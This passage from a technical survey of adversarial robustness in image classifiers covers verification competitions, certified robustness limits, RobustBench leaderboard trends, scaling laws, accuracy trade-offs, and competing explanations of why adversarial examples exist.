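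The 2025 results also show that a tool's proof can be wrong. One benchmark set, SoundnessBench, tests tools on problems with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 properties, but CORA returned a proof for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. The organisers penalised neither tool for these proofs under the strict scoring rule. Rounding errors made some counterexamples work on one computer and fail on another, so the organisers then rescored the competition, accepting counterexamples that missed a boundary by up to one part in a million. CORA's count of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17, increases that exactly match their numbers of SoundnessBench proofs.

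A third tool, NNV, came first on the CIFAR-100 set under the strict rule, returning proofs for 190 of the 200 problems. But α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools gave contradictory answers on at least 19 problems, and the rescoring counted 19 errors against NNV. The errors probably came from one of NNV's methods that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for counterexamples. A counterexample now refutes a rival tool's proof only if it violates the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points but the rival's proof stands, so two tools can earn points for opposite answers to the same question.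 The organisers accept this as a compromise because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding. α,β-CROWN finished first again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT in a field of 13 tools.

Kaulen and colleagues set out a longer-term aim of requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a user who relies on a certificate from one of these tools also relies on a large piece of software having no bugs.

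### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one norm and one radius. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, studied how far a proof for one norm extends to others. The largest L2 ball inside the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius of 0.5. In Croce and Hein's experiments on ordinary networks, no adversarial example found in the L1 ball was also in the L∞ ball, or vice versa.

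Croce and Hein also found a partial remedy. If a CIFAR-10 network has proofs for an L1 radius of 2 and an L∞ radius of 2/255, these guarantee an L2 radius of about 0.037. If the network is also a single linear function across both balls, their formula gives about 0.125. They trained networks to have such wide linear regions, and these were the first with useful proofs for L1, L2 and L∞ at the same time. Other researchers have extended proofs to rotations and similar changes.

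A certificate also doesn't show whether the label is right. A network that calls every picture a frog can be certified at any radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified images, but the theorem that extends it to new images assumes that the adversary alters pictures drawn at random. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the picture, as in the test set attack that Gilmer's group described. Certified networks are vulnerable to this attack because their clean accuracy is low. SLL X-Large gets 26.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the attacker would need about four tries on average to find a mistake.

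### Who uses certificates

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted certified image classifiers since Mangal's group wrote in 2023. However, the tools have moved somewhat closer to engineering practice. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, documents a function that checks a network's robustness with the α,β-CROWN algorithm and demonstrates it on ACAS Xu. MathWorks also helped fund the 2025 competition.

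Aviation has the clearest reason to want proofs, because regulators must approve safety-critical aircraft functions. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, gave the competition three networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical component will last. The properties to check include robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in a few of the readings, and rules of the form "if the inputs are in this range, the estimate must be in that one". In 2025 six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems and found 23 violations. Collins described the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, so this was preparation for certification, not a certified product. The company also published a technical report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2023 on using formal methods to assure systems that learn.

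ISO/IEC 24029-2, a technical standard published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It gives engineers a common procedure but does not require a classifier to reach a certified accuracy before it is sold. The aviation work has also concentrated on small networks with physically meaningful inputs, for which an engineer can write down the right answer across a whole range of situations. The norm ball was meant to stand in for such a specification in photographs, where certificates remain research results.

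## How much of the simple problem has been solved?

Nobody can yet prove much about the strongest image classifiers, so the best record of progress is their AutoAttack scores, which are upper bounds.

### The record on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes an early copy of the leaderboard. Under the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, Mądry's network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best entry of late 2020 has 65.87%. Croce and colleagues publish tables for later networks alongside a library of downloadable models. The top CIFAR-10 entry in those tables comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the networks below are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width.

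| Entry | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's team, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon's team, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Gowal's team, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Gowal's team, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
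| Zekai Wang's team, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson's team, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies 94.78% of clean images but none under attack. The best robust accuracy rose by 21.8 percentage points in the three years to late 2020 and by 7.8 in the next four years.

Which network leads depends on the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a network modified with MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse removes small variations in a finished network's internal features. Croce's group, which records the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network, gives the same network 73.10%, probably because of a stronger attack. In the group's tables, all six MeanSparse networks, across four test settings, score slightly below the unmodified networks of the same architecture.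 The 2024 record of 73.71% therefore looks more reliable than 75.28%.

### Where the gains came from

The most informative comparisons keep the network fixed. On the WideResNet-34-10 that Mądry's team used, with no added images, better training alone raised robust accuracy from 44.04% to 56.17% by 2020. TRADES contributed much of that gain. It splits robust error into two parts: the images the network misclassifies without any perturbation, and the other images whose predicted label changes somewhere in the ball. The developer can then choose how heavily training weighs the second part.

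More training images helped about as much. In 2020 Gowal's team trained the same WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs, and its robust accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. A year later they reached 66.10% by replacing the extra photographs with generated images, and in 2023 Zekai Wang's team reached 70.69% with the same architecture and images from a better generator.

Model size mattered less. In each of three sets of results from these teams, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 added about three points. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did not raise the CIFAR-10 record. The best one in the tables of Croce's group reaches 57.58% robust accuracy.

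### ImageNet

On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and a limit of 4/255, the record began lower and climbed further.

| Entry | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom's team, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| Salman's team, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| Salman's team, 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| Mo's team, 2022 | Swin-B, transformer | 74.66 | 38.30 |
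| Debenedetti's team, 2022 | XCiT-L12, transformer | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| Liu's team, 2023 | Swin-B, transformer | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| Liu's team, 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| Liu's team, 2023 | Swin-L, transformer | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| MIMIR, 2023 | Swin-L, transformer | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Large modern networks and better training recipes probably explain most of the rise. Transformers hold the top two places, but Mo's Swin-B barely beat a convolutional network from 2020, and the same architecture gained almost 18 points a year later with a different recipe. Liu's team also trained a modern convolutional network that came within 1.1 points of their best transformer. Added data seems to explain less of the rise, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey aren't marked as using extra training data, although such marks don't always count pretraining.

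The top-ranked models have similar scores, and some are closely related. If the scores come from 5,000 images, as in the evaluation command that Croce and colleagues give, the newest leader is ahead by six images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models of February 2025 and dropped seven because they were Liu's ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, smaller versions of those two, or networks that other teams had built on them.

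### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough computing power. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower the more closely the generated images resemble real ones and would be 0 for a perfect generator. Each network saw almost every image only once. The team then fitted a formula to the loss of the finished networks under attack:

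L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, the second is the loss that more images would remove, and E is the loss that neither would remove. Better images lower E but slightly raise B. For perfect images the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with N times D, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation.

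The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. For this network and its best generator, the formula puts most of the loss in the floor (about 0.56), with about 0.06 from network size and 0.08 from data. The team's conversion (accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × L, where L is the loss) turns the total into roughly 73% accuracy, close to the measured 73.71%. By the same arithmetic, ten times the parameters and ten times the images would add about four points, and an infinitely large network with infinitely many images of that quality would reach about 84%. Perfect images would raise that limit to about 90%.

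The team estimated that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The formula was more useful for ordinary amounts of computation, where it showed that earlier teams had trained networks too large for their data. With the same computation as the previous record, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, compared with the record's 70.69%.

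*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 robustness as reaching a plateau near 90%, but that figure is an extrapolation, 16 points above the best network anyone has trained. A second formula in the study, which fits the lowest-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the ceiling near 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with one recipe, so a different architecture or training method could have a different ceiling.

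### Pictures that fool people too

The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. To find out whether people could still recognise these pictures, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the attacked versions at their own pace, noting high or low confidence, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which the team assumed without testing, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 28% of the network's failures. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network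 and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as with a horse that had come to look like a dog.

The 28% is a share of all the network's failures, including the 632 pictures it got wrong before any attack (its clean accuracy is 93.68%). The attack caused only the other 1,997. Between 5% and 36% of these successful attacks also mislead people, depending on how many of the invalid pictures were among the 632. The true figure is probably nearer 36%, since people recognised most of the originals.

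The team acknowledges that three colleagues who know the dataset well are a small sample, and that its 90% is not a human robust accuracy, because the adversary was attacking the network. An adversary who could optimise against a person might fool people more often. The agreement between the human score and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but it may not last. Other researchers have found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the share of spoiled pictures could grow as networks improve.

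The result weakens the test, which assumes that every point in the ball keeps its label. That assumption does not always hold on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When the team removed the 727 invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human score rose to 96.46%.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than ordinary networks do. Bunzel measured the gap for all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings by subtracting an ordinary network's accuracy from each robust network's clean accuracy. He compared them with several ordinary networks, including the best one published and one with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

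| Test | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The captions to Bunzel's charts contradict his tables, and in one caption he says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although he reports 93.6% for the leading network in the text. In about half the cases he also had to substitute a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. His averages mix networks from 2018 with networks from 2024, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose now.

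Mądry's robust network lost about eight points of accuracy on clean pictures in 2017. Zekai Wang's team trained a robust WideResNet-28-10 in 2023 that scores 92.44% on clean pictures, 3.6 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary network of that design and 2.3 below the one in RobustBench. These gaps understate the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network also learned from millions of synthetic images that the ordinary one never saw. A fair test would train both on the same images.

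The smaller loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs also lowers Goodfellow's threshold, the share of attacked inputs above which a robust network makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary one. The threshold was about 15% for Mądry's network. It is about 2% for the 2024 record holder when compared with the same ordinary network, and about 7% when compared with the best ordinary network on Bunzel's list, which is 99.5% accurate.

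### Could anyone reach 100%?

Theorists disagree about whether some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 paper by Tsipras, Mądry and others, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, as the main argument that it is. To see how this could happen, suppose every input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that matches the label nine times out of ten. It also has 10,000 weak features, which are random numbers with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

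A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.87% of the time. But an adversary allowed to change each number by 0.06 can shift the weak features of one class exactly onto those of the other, which cuts the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. Attacked inputs from the first class differ from clean inputs from the second only in that their strong feature is +1 nine times as often. So a classifier that wrongly answers "first class" on a share δ of clean second-class inputs can correctly give that answer on at most a share 9δ of attacked first-class inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 9% robust accuracy.

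Another argument, made by Schmidt and colleagues in 2018 and cited by Bartoldson's group, is that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. For example, one class's inputs might be a fixed pattern of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation 5, with the signs of the pattern reversed for a second class. A learner who has seen a single example can use it as the weights of a linear classifier and get more than 99.9% of new inputs right, with a typical score of 10,000. An adversary with an L∞ limit of 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are mostly noise, that is about 20,000, enough to flip nearly every answer. If the learner averages 25 examples, much of the noise cancels, the adversary can lower the score by only about 5,800, and accuracy under attack is also above 99.9%. This fits the leaderboard, where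 added images brought some of the largest gains.

In high dimensions, a classifier that rarely errs can still have errors close to typical inputs. If inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of 3,072 values, and a classifier errs on 0.1% of them, then at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of 3.1σ from an error. A typical input has length 55σ, so a change of less than 6% of that length can cause an error. This helps explain how Gilmer's group could so easily find errors in models that almost never erred on random inputs. Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, though, and nobody knows how closely the result applies to them.

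Mangal and colleagues argue, on the other side, that a perfectly robust function exists. Their argument holds if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, which a finite set of photographs can't establish. In the example with one strong feature, any two sampled inputs will differ by far more than 0.12 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. Some function is therefore correct on the balls around all of them, but only someone who had already seen the test inputs could write it down. A function can also be scored as correct on the benchmark for labeling the horse that became a dog "horse", but most people would say that label was wrong.

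Better methods have so far improved clean and robust accuracy together, which the theory of an unavoidable trade-off also has to explain. Mądry's network misclassifies 12.9% of test pictures without an attack and another 43.1% under attack, 56% in total. For the 2024 record holder, the figures are 6.3% and 20.0%, about half as large. The trade-off is still visible among methods of the same generation. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has 95.19% clean accuracy (about 1.5 points above the record holder) and 69.71% robust accuracy (about 4 points below).

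In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) attributes part of the trade-off to a network's last layer, which usually scores a class by multiplying the image's features by a set of weights. He compares this with a rule that picks the class whose centre is nearest to those features. In the networks he measured, shifting the features by a tenth of their length can change the usual score for the correct class by about 25% and the distance by at most about 10%. He argues that the distance rule is therefore more robust but worse at telling similar classes apart.

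The argument is weaker than it looks, because labels depend only on differences between scores. The squared distance to a centre w is |z|² − 2z·w + |w|², and |z|² is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest centre is equivalent to using an ordinary last layer with particular offsets. Any advantage must come from the features that training produces. Wang reports that his full method improves several leading robust networks, but it also makes the output jump abruptly, and he had to design a special attack to test it. Many defences of this kind were later broken by stronger attacks, so the gains need to be confirmed by outside attackers.

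### Has progress stopped?

Carlini's complaint that the best defences had improved little in four years is fairly accurate for CIFAR-10, where the record robust accuracy rose from 65.87% to 71.07% between late 2020 and 2023. But it is wrong for ImageNet, where the record rose from 38.14% to 59.68% over about the same period, more than in any earlier stretch.

The case for a plateau is stronger after that. In July 2026, Bunzel found no network on RobustBench newer than 2024. Perhaps nobody has a better network, or researchers have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting. A third explanation, based on the scaling law, is that the next few points on CIFAR-10 may require a hundred times as much computing as the last ones, and few laboratories would use that much on such a simple dataset.

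The best networks are still below the ceiling, so it doesn't explain why progress has halted. On the pictures that Bartoldson's team judged valid, the best network is 17 percentage points less accurate than human viewers. With a hundred classes instead of ten, at the same radius, the best network in the tables of Croce and colleagues is only 42.66% accurate under attack.

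## Does failing the test reveal deep brittleness?

Even the best networks fail the norm-ball test on many images. Defenders of the proxy take these failures as a sign that the networks have learned the wrong things and will fail elsewhere too. Whether that follows depends on why adversarial examples exist, which researchers still dispute. Some attribute them to the images themselves, some to how networks store what they have learned, and some to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Several of these explanations may be partly right, but they give very different reasons to worry about a network that nobody is attacking.

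### Real evidence that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks learn faint patterns that actually predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that works equally well. An adversary can then reverse the pattern without changing anything a person would notice.

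The group, which includes Mądry, defines a feature f as any rule that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is

without attack: E [ y · f(x) ]

under attack: E [ min over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful but non-robust feature has a usefulness that is clearly positive without an attack and negative under one. The previous section's example, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, contains both robust and non-robust features. After rescaling, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.8 without an attack and 0.74 under one. The average of the weak features has 0.95 without an attack and −0.95 under one. A learner judged on clean accuracy would be right to choose the average over the strong feature.

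To test the idea on photographs, the group built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Make a small adversarial change, so that an ordinary network calls the picture a cat.
3. File the picture under "cat", although any person would still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on nothing but such pictures, and test it on unmodified pictures with their correct labels.

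When the group chose each picture's new class at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. A network trained on the original pictures got 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, pointed out that part of the 63.3% may come from visible features that the attack slightly strengthened. His comment appeared in a set of published responses, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

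A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving each class one fixed wrong label, so every dog is labeled "cat". A network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get every dog in the test set wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the second.

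The experiment is good evidence that some adversarial changes carry real information about the class, but Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes too. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. A failure inside the ball could therefore come from a real pattern or from a quirk of one training run, and robust accuracy does not distinguish between them.

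Some of the real patterns are also more suspect than others. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns entangled with features people use from patterns that are only artefacts of the dataset. A fine texture that goes with fur would be an example of the first kind. It should remain predictive wherever there are furry animals, whereas an artefact could be absent from the next batch of photographs.

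Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people choose the notion of similarity that the network violates. The defenders' claim is therefore partly right. The network has not learned to recognize frogs the way people do, but what it has learned is good evidence about frogs, at least in pictures from the same source as its training pictures.

### Ordinary errors that happen to be close

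Another explanation doesn't rely on hidden patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from the unsurprising fact that classifiers make mistakes on pictures with random noise. They argue that a classifier that makes such mistakes must also make mistakes on pictures very close to the clean one.

For a linear classifier the connection is exact. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at an L2 distance of

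d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the radius from randomized smoothing, written in terms of the error rate. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.54 away from the original, more than twenty times as far. Noise that moves each value by about 25 colour steps causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a well-aimed change of about one step per value causes an error every time.

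Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford's group measured both the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most images fell close to the formula for linear models. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula can be far off for a single image.

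Ford's group also used the geometric theorem behind the previous section's 3.1σ example. The theorem applies without further assumptions to noisy copies of a photograph, because these do follow a normal distribution. To keep the typical noisy copy at σ = 0.1 at least 0.5 away from any error, a classifier would have to err on fewer than three noisy copies in ten million. The group trained a network on noisy pictures at σ = 0.15, and it still got 22.5% of noisy test pictures wrong.

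This has a direct bearing on ordinary use, because one can also run the formula in the other direction. Suppose an attack finds the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, and the boundary there is roughly flat. The expected error rates in random noise are then:

| Standard deviation of the noise | In colour steps | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | practically zero |
| 0.05 | 13 | about 2 in a million |
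| 0.1 | 25 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 12% |

A failure at this distance is almost no evidence that the network will fail on images from a decent camera in daylight, but it is a fair warning that it may fail on grainy pictures taken at night. Robustness to small worst-case changes doesn't always bring robustness to noise. Mądry's digit network, for example, resists such changes but does no better in noise.

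### Too many features for the space

Since 2025, two groups have developed an explanation based on how networks store information. A network may need to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or sky, in a layer with only a few hundred dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the layer and letting the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures contain few of these features, so the interference stays small.

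An adversary can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature to the cat reading, but 0.5 in total. The linear classifier in the first section failed in the same way, except that the small changes added up across pixels instead of features inside the network.

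Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used small networks with a bottleneck that forces features to overlap, which is called superposition. They calculated the best possible attack from the feature directions alone, then ran projected gradient descent (PGD) without using that calculation. The two attacks changed the input in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random changes scored about 0. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when the networks arranged their features alike, and in 5% when the arrangements differed. The group also found the predicted structure in image transformers, most of which had an added bottleneck. They describe superposition as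 sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a bolder case that superposition is a cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition, which is evidence that each affects the other. In ResNet18, an image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They measured it indirectly, by how well a second network could separate a layer's activity into features. The separation worked better for robust versions, which fits their account. In the last group of layers, images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean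 images did. But Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their proxies may miss something and that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

If adversarial failures come from packing features too tightly, a network could fail inside the norm ball even with sound features for cats and dogs, so the failure is poor evidence of bad concepts. The errors would appear mainly when many unrelated features activate together, which natural images rarely cause. A robust network would have to keep its features further apart and so could hold fewer of them, which could account for part of the loss in clean accuracy.

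### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied inputs far from the photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample the manifold for "cat", for example, they start with an image of random noise and change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat" until it exceeds 90%.

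To estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, they mainly use the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4, since almost all the spread lies along one line.

For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in a class it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet the network's ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension allowed only two settings, 20 dimensions would allow about a million combinations, and the number of combinations in 3,060 dimensions would have 922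 digits. The group calls this mismatch exponential misalignment, and concludes that adversarial examples exist because such a large region passes close to every picture.

Salvatore's group then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, although nobody had trained them for that. The regions of the most robust still averaged about 250 dimensions. Samples from nearly all the regions looked like noise to a person. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, in the classes with the smallest regions. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions of 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only noise, from regions of 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions.

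Part of this striking pattern comes from the method itself. The search starts from noise that fills all 3,072 dimensions evenly. If a slight change to the noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the end points stay as scattered as the starting points, and the ratio comes out near 3,072. The ratio therefore largely reflects how far the search had to travel, which is close to measuring how easily the network is fooled. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the fixed 90% threshold excludes many real cats and also makes the search go further.

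The evidence that dimension causes fragility comes from a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That still leaves a distance of about 7, fourteen times the usual L2 radius, so the toy model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes photographs in a dataset, while people also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and through heavy static. Nobody has measured the full set of images that people would call a cat, but it could not plausibly include the noise images that the networks accept at 90% confidence. That part of the finding does support the claim that these networks lack something basic.

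What these networks lack may have little to do with any particular concept. In the same test on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, a string of random letters gave a region as large as "a photo of a bedroom" did, with more than 135,000 dimensions. Since a meaningless string also has a huge region, the size of the bedroom region can hardly be a sign that CLIP has a faulty concept of bedrooms.

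Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. Good behaviour over every possible image and text involves an even larger space of inputs than good perception does, and they think it may be harder to achieve. They measured only perception, so their extension to values is an analogy, like Fort's.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that even untrained convolutional networks, which have learned no concepts, have adversarial examples. Their networks have random weights and sort inputs into two classes by the sign of one output. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length flips that sign. Other researchers had proved similar results for fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next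 layer.

A simplified version of the argument, which follows the gradient continuously, goes like this:

1. With high probability, the output is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient downhill over that distance lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. That is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. A negative one turns positive in the same way.

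Neither constant grows with the number of pixels, d, whereas the length of the picture, ‖x‖, grows with √d. The change needed is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the picture's length as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 picture with typical values around 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5, the usual L2 radius, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers whose widths don't grow much, and a smooth activation. This excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too.

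The theorem covers networks before training, and training changes them. It still undermines the inference that failing networks have learned bad concepts, because an untrained network can fail without having learned any concepts. Networks with these architectures seem to start out vulnerable to small adversarial changes, and ordinary training doesn't remove that vulnerability.

Some theorists have argued that no classifier of any kind could escape. In a result by Shafahi and colleagues, U is the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube of possible images. If the classifier assigns the class less than half the cube, a random picture from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

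1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If pictures were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and the probability at ε = 1 would be above 99%. Real pictures are not spread evenly. If a class used only half the range of each of its 3,072 values, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* by shrinking photographs to several resolutions. The region each class occupies got exponentially smaller as the number of pixels grew, contrary to what the inevitability theorems assume. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, on both standard and robust networks. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of real data or the design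 of the networks.

Increasing the resolution of a dog photograph should not degrade what a network has learned about dogs, so the test must partly measure the number of pixels. But dimension can't fully explain the results, because the 2024 record holder and an ordinary network both take 3,072 numbers as input, and only the record holder has any accuracy under attack.

### What a failure says about ordinary use

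A classifier's failure inside the norm ball is weak evidence of how often it will err on ordinary pictures. The standard WideResNet-28-10 fails on every attacked picture, but it makes slightly fewer mistakes on clean pictures than the 2024 robustness record holder.

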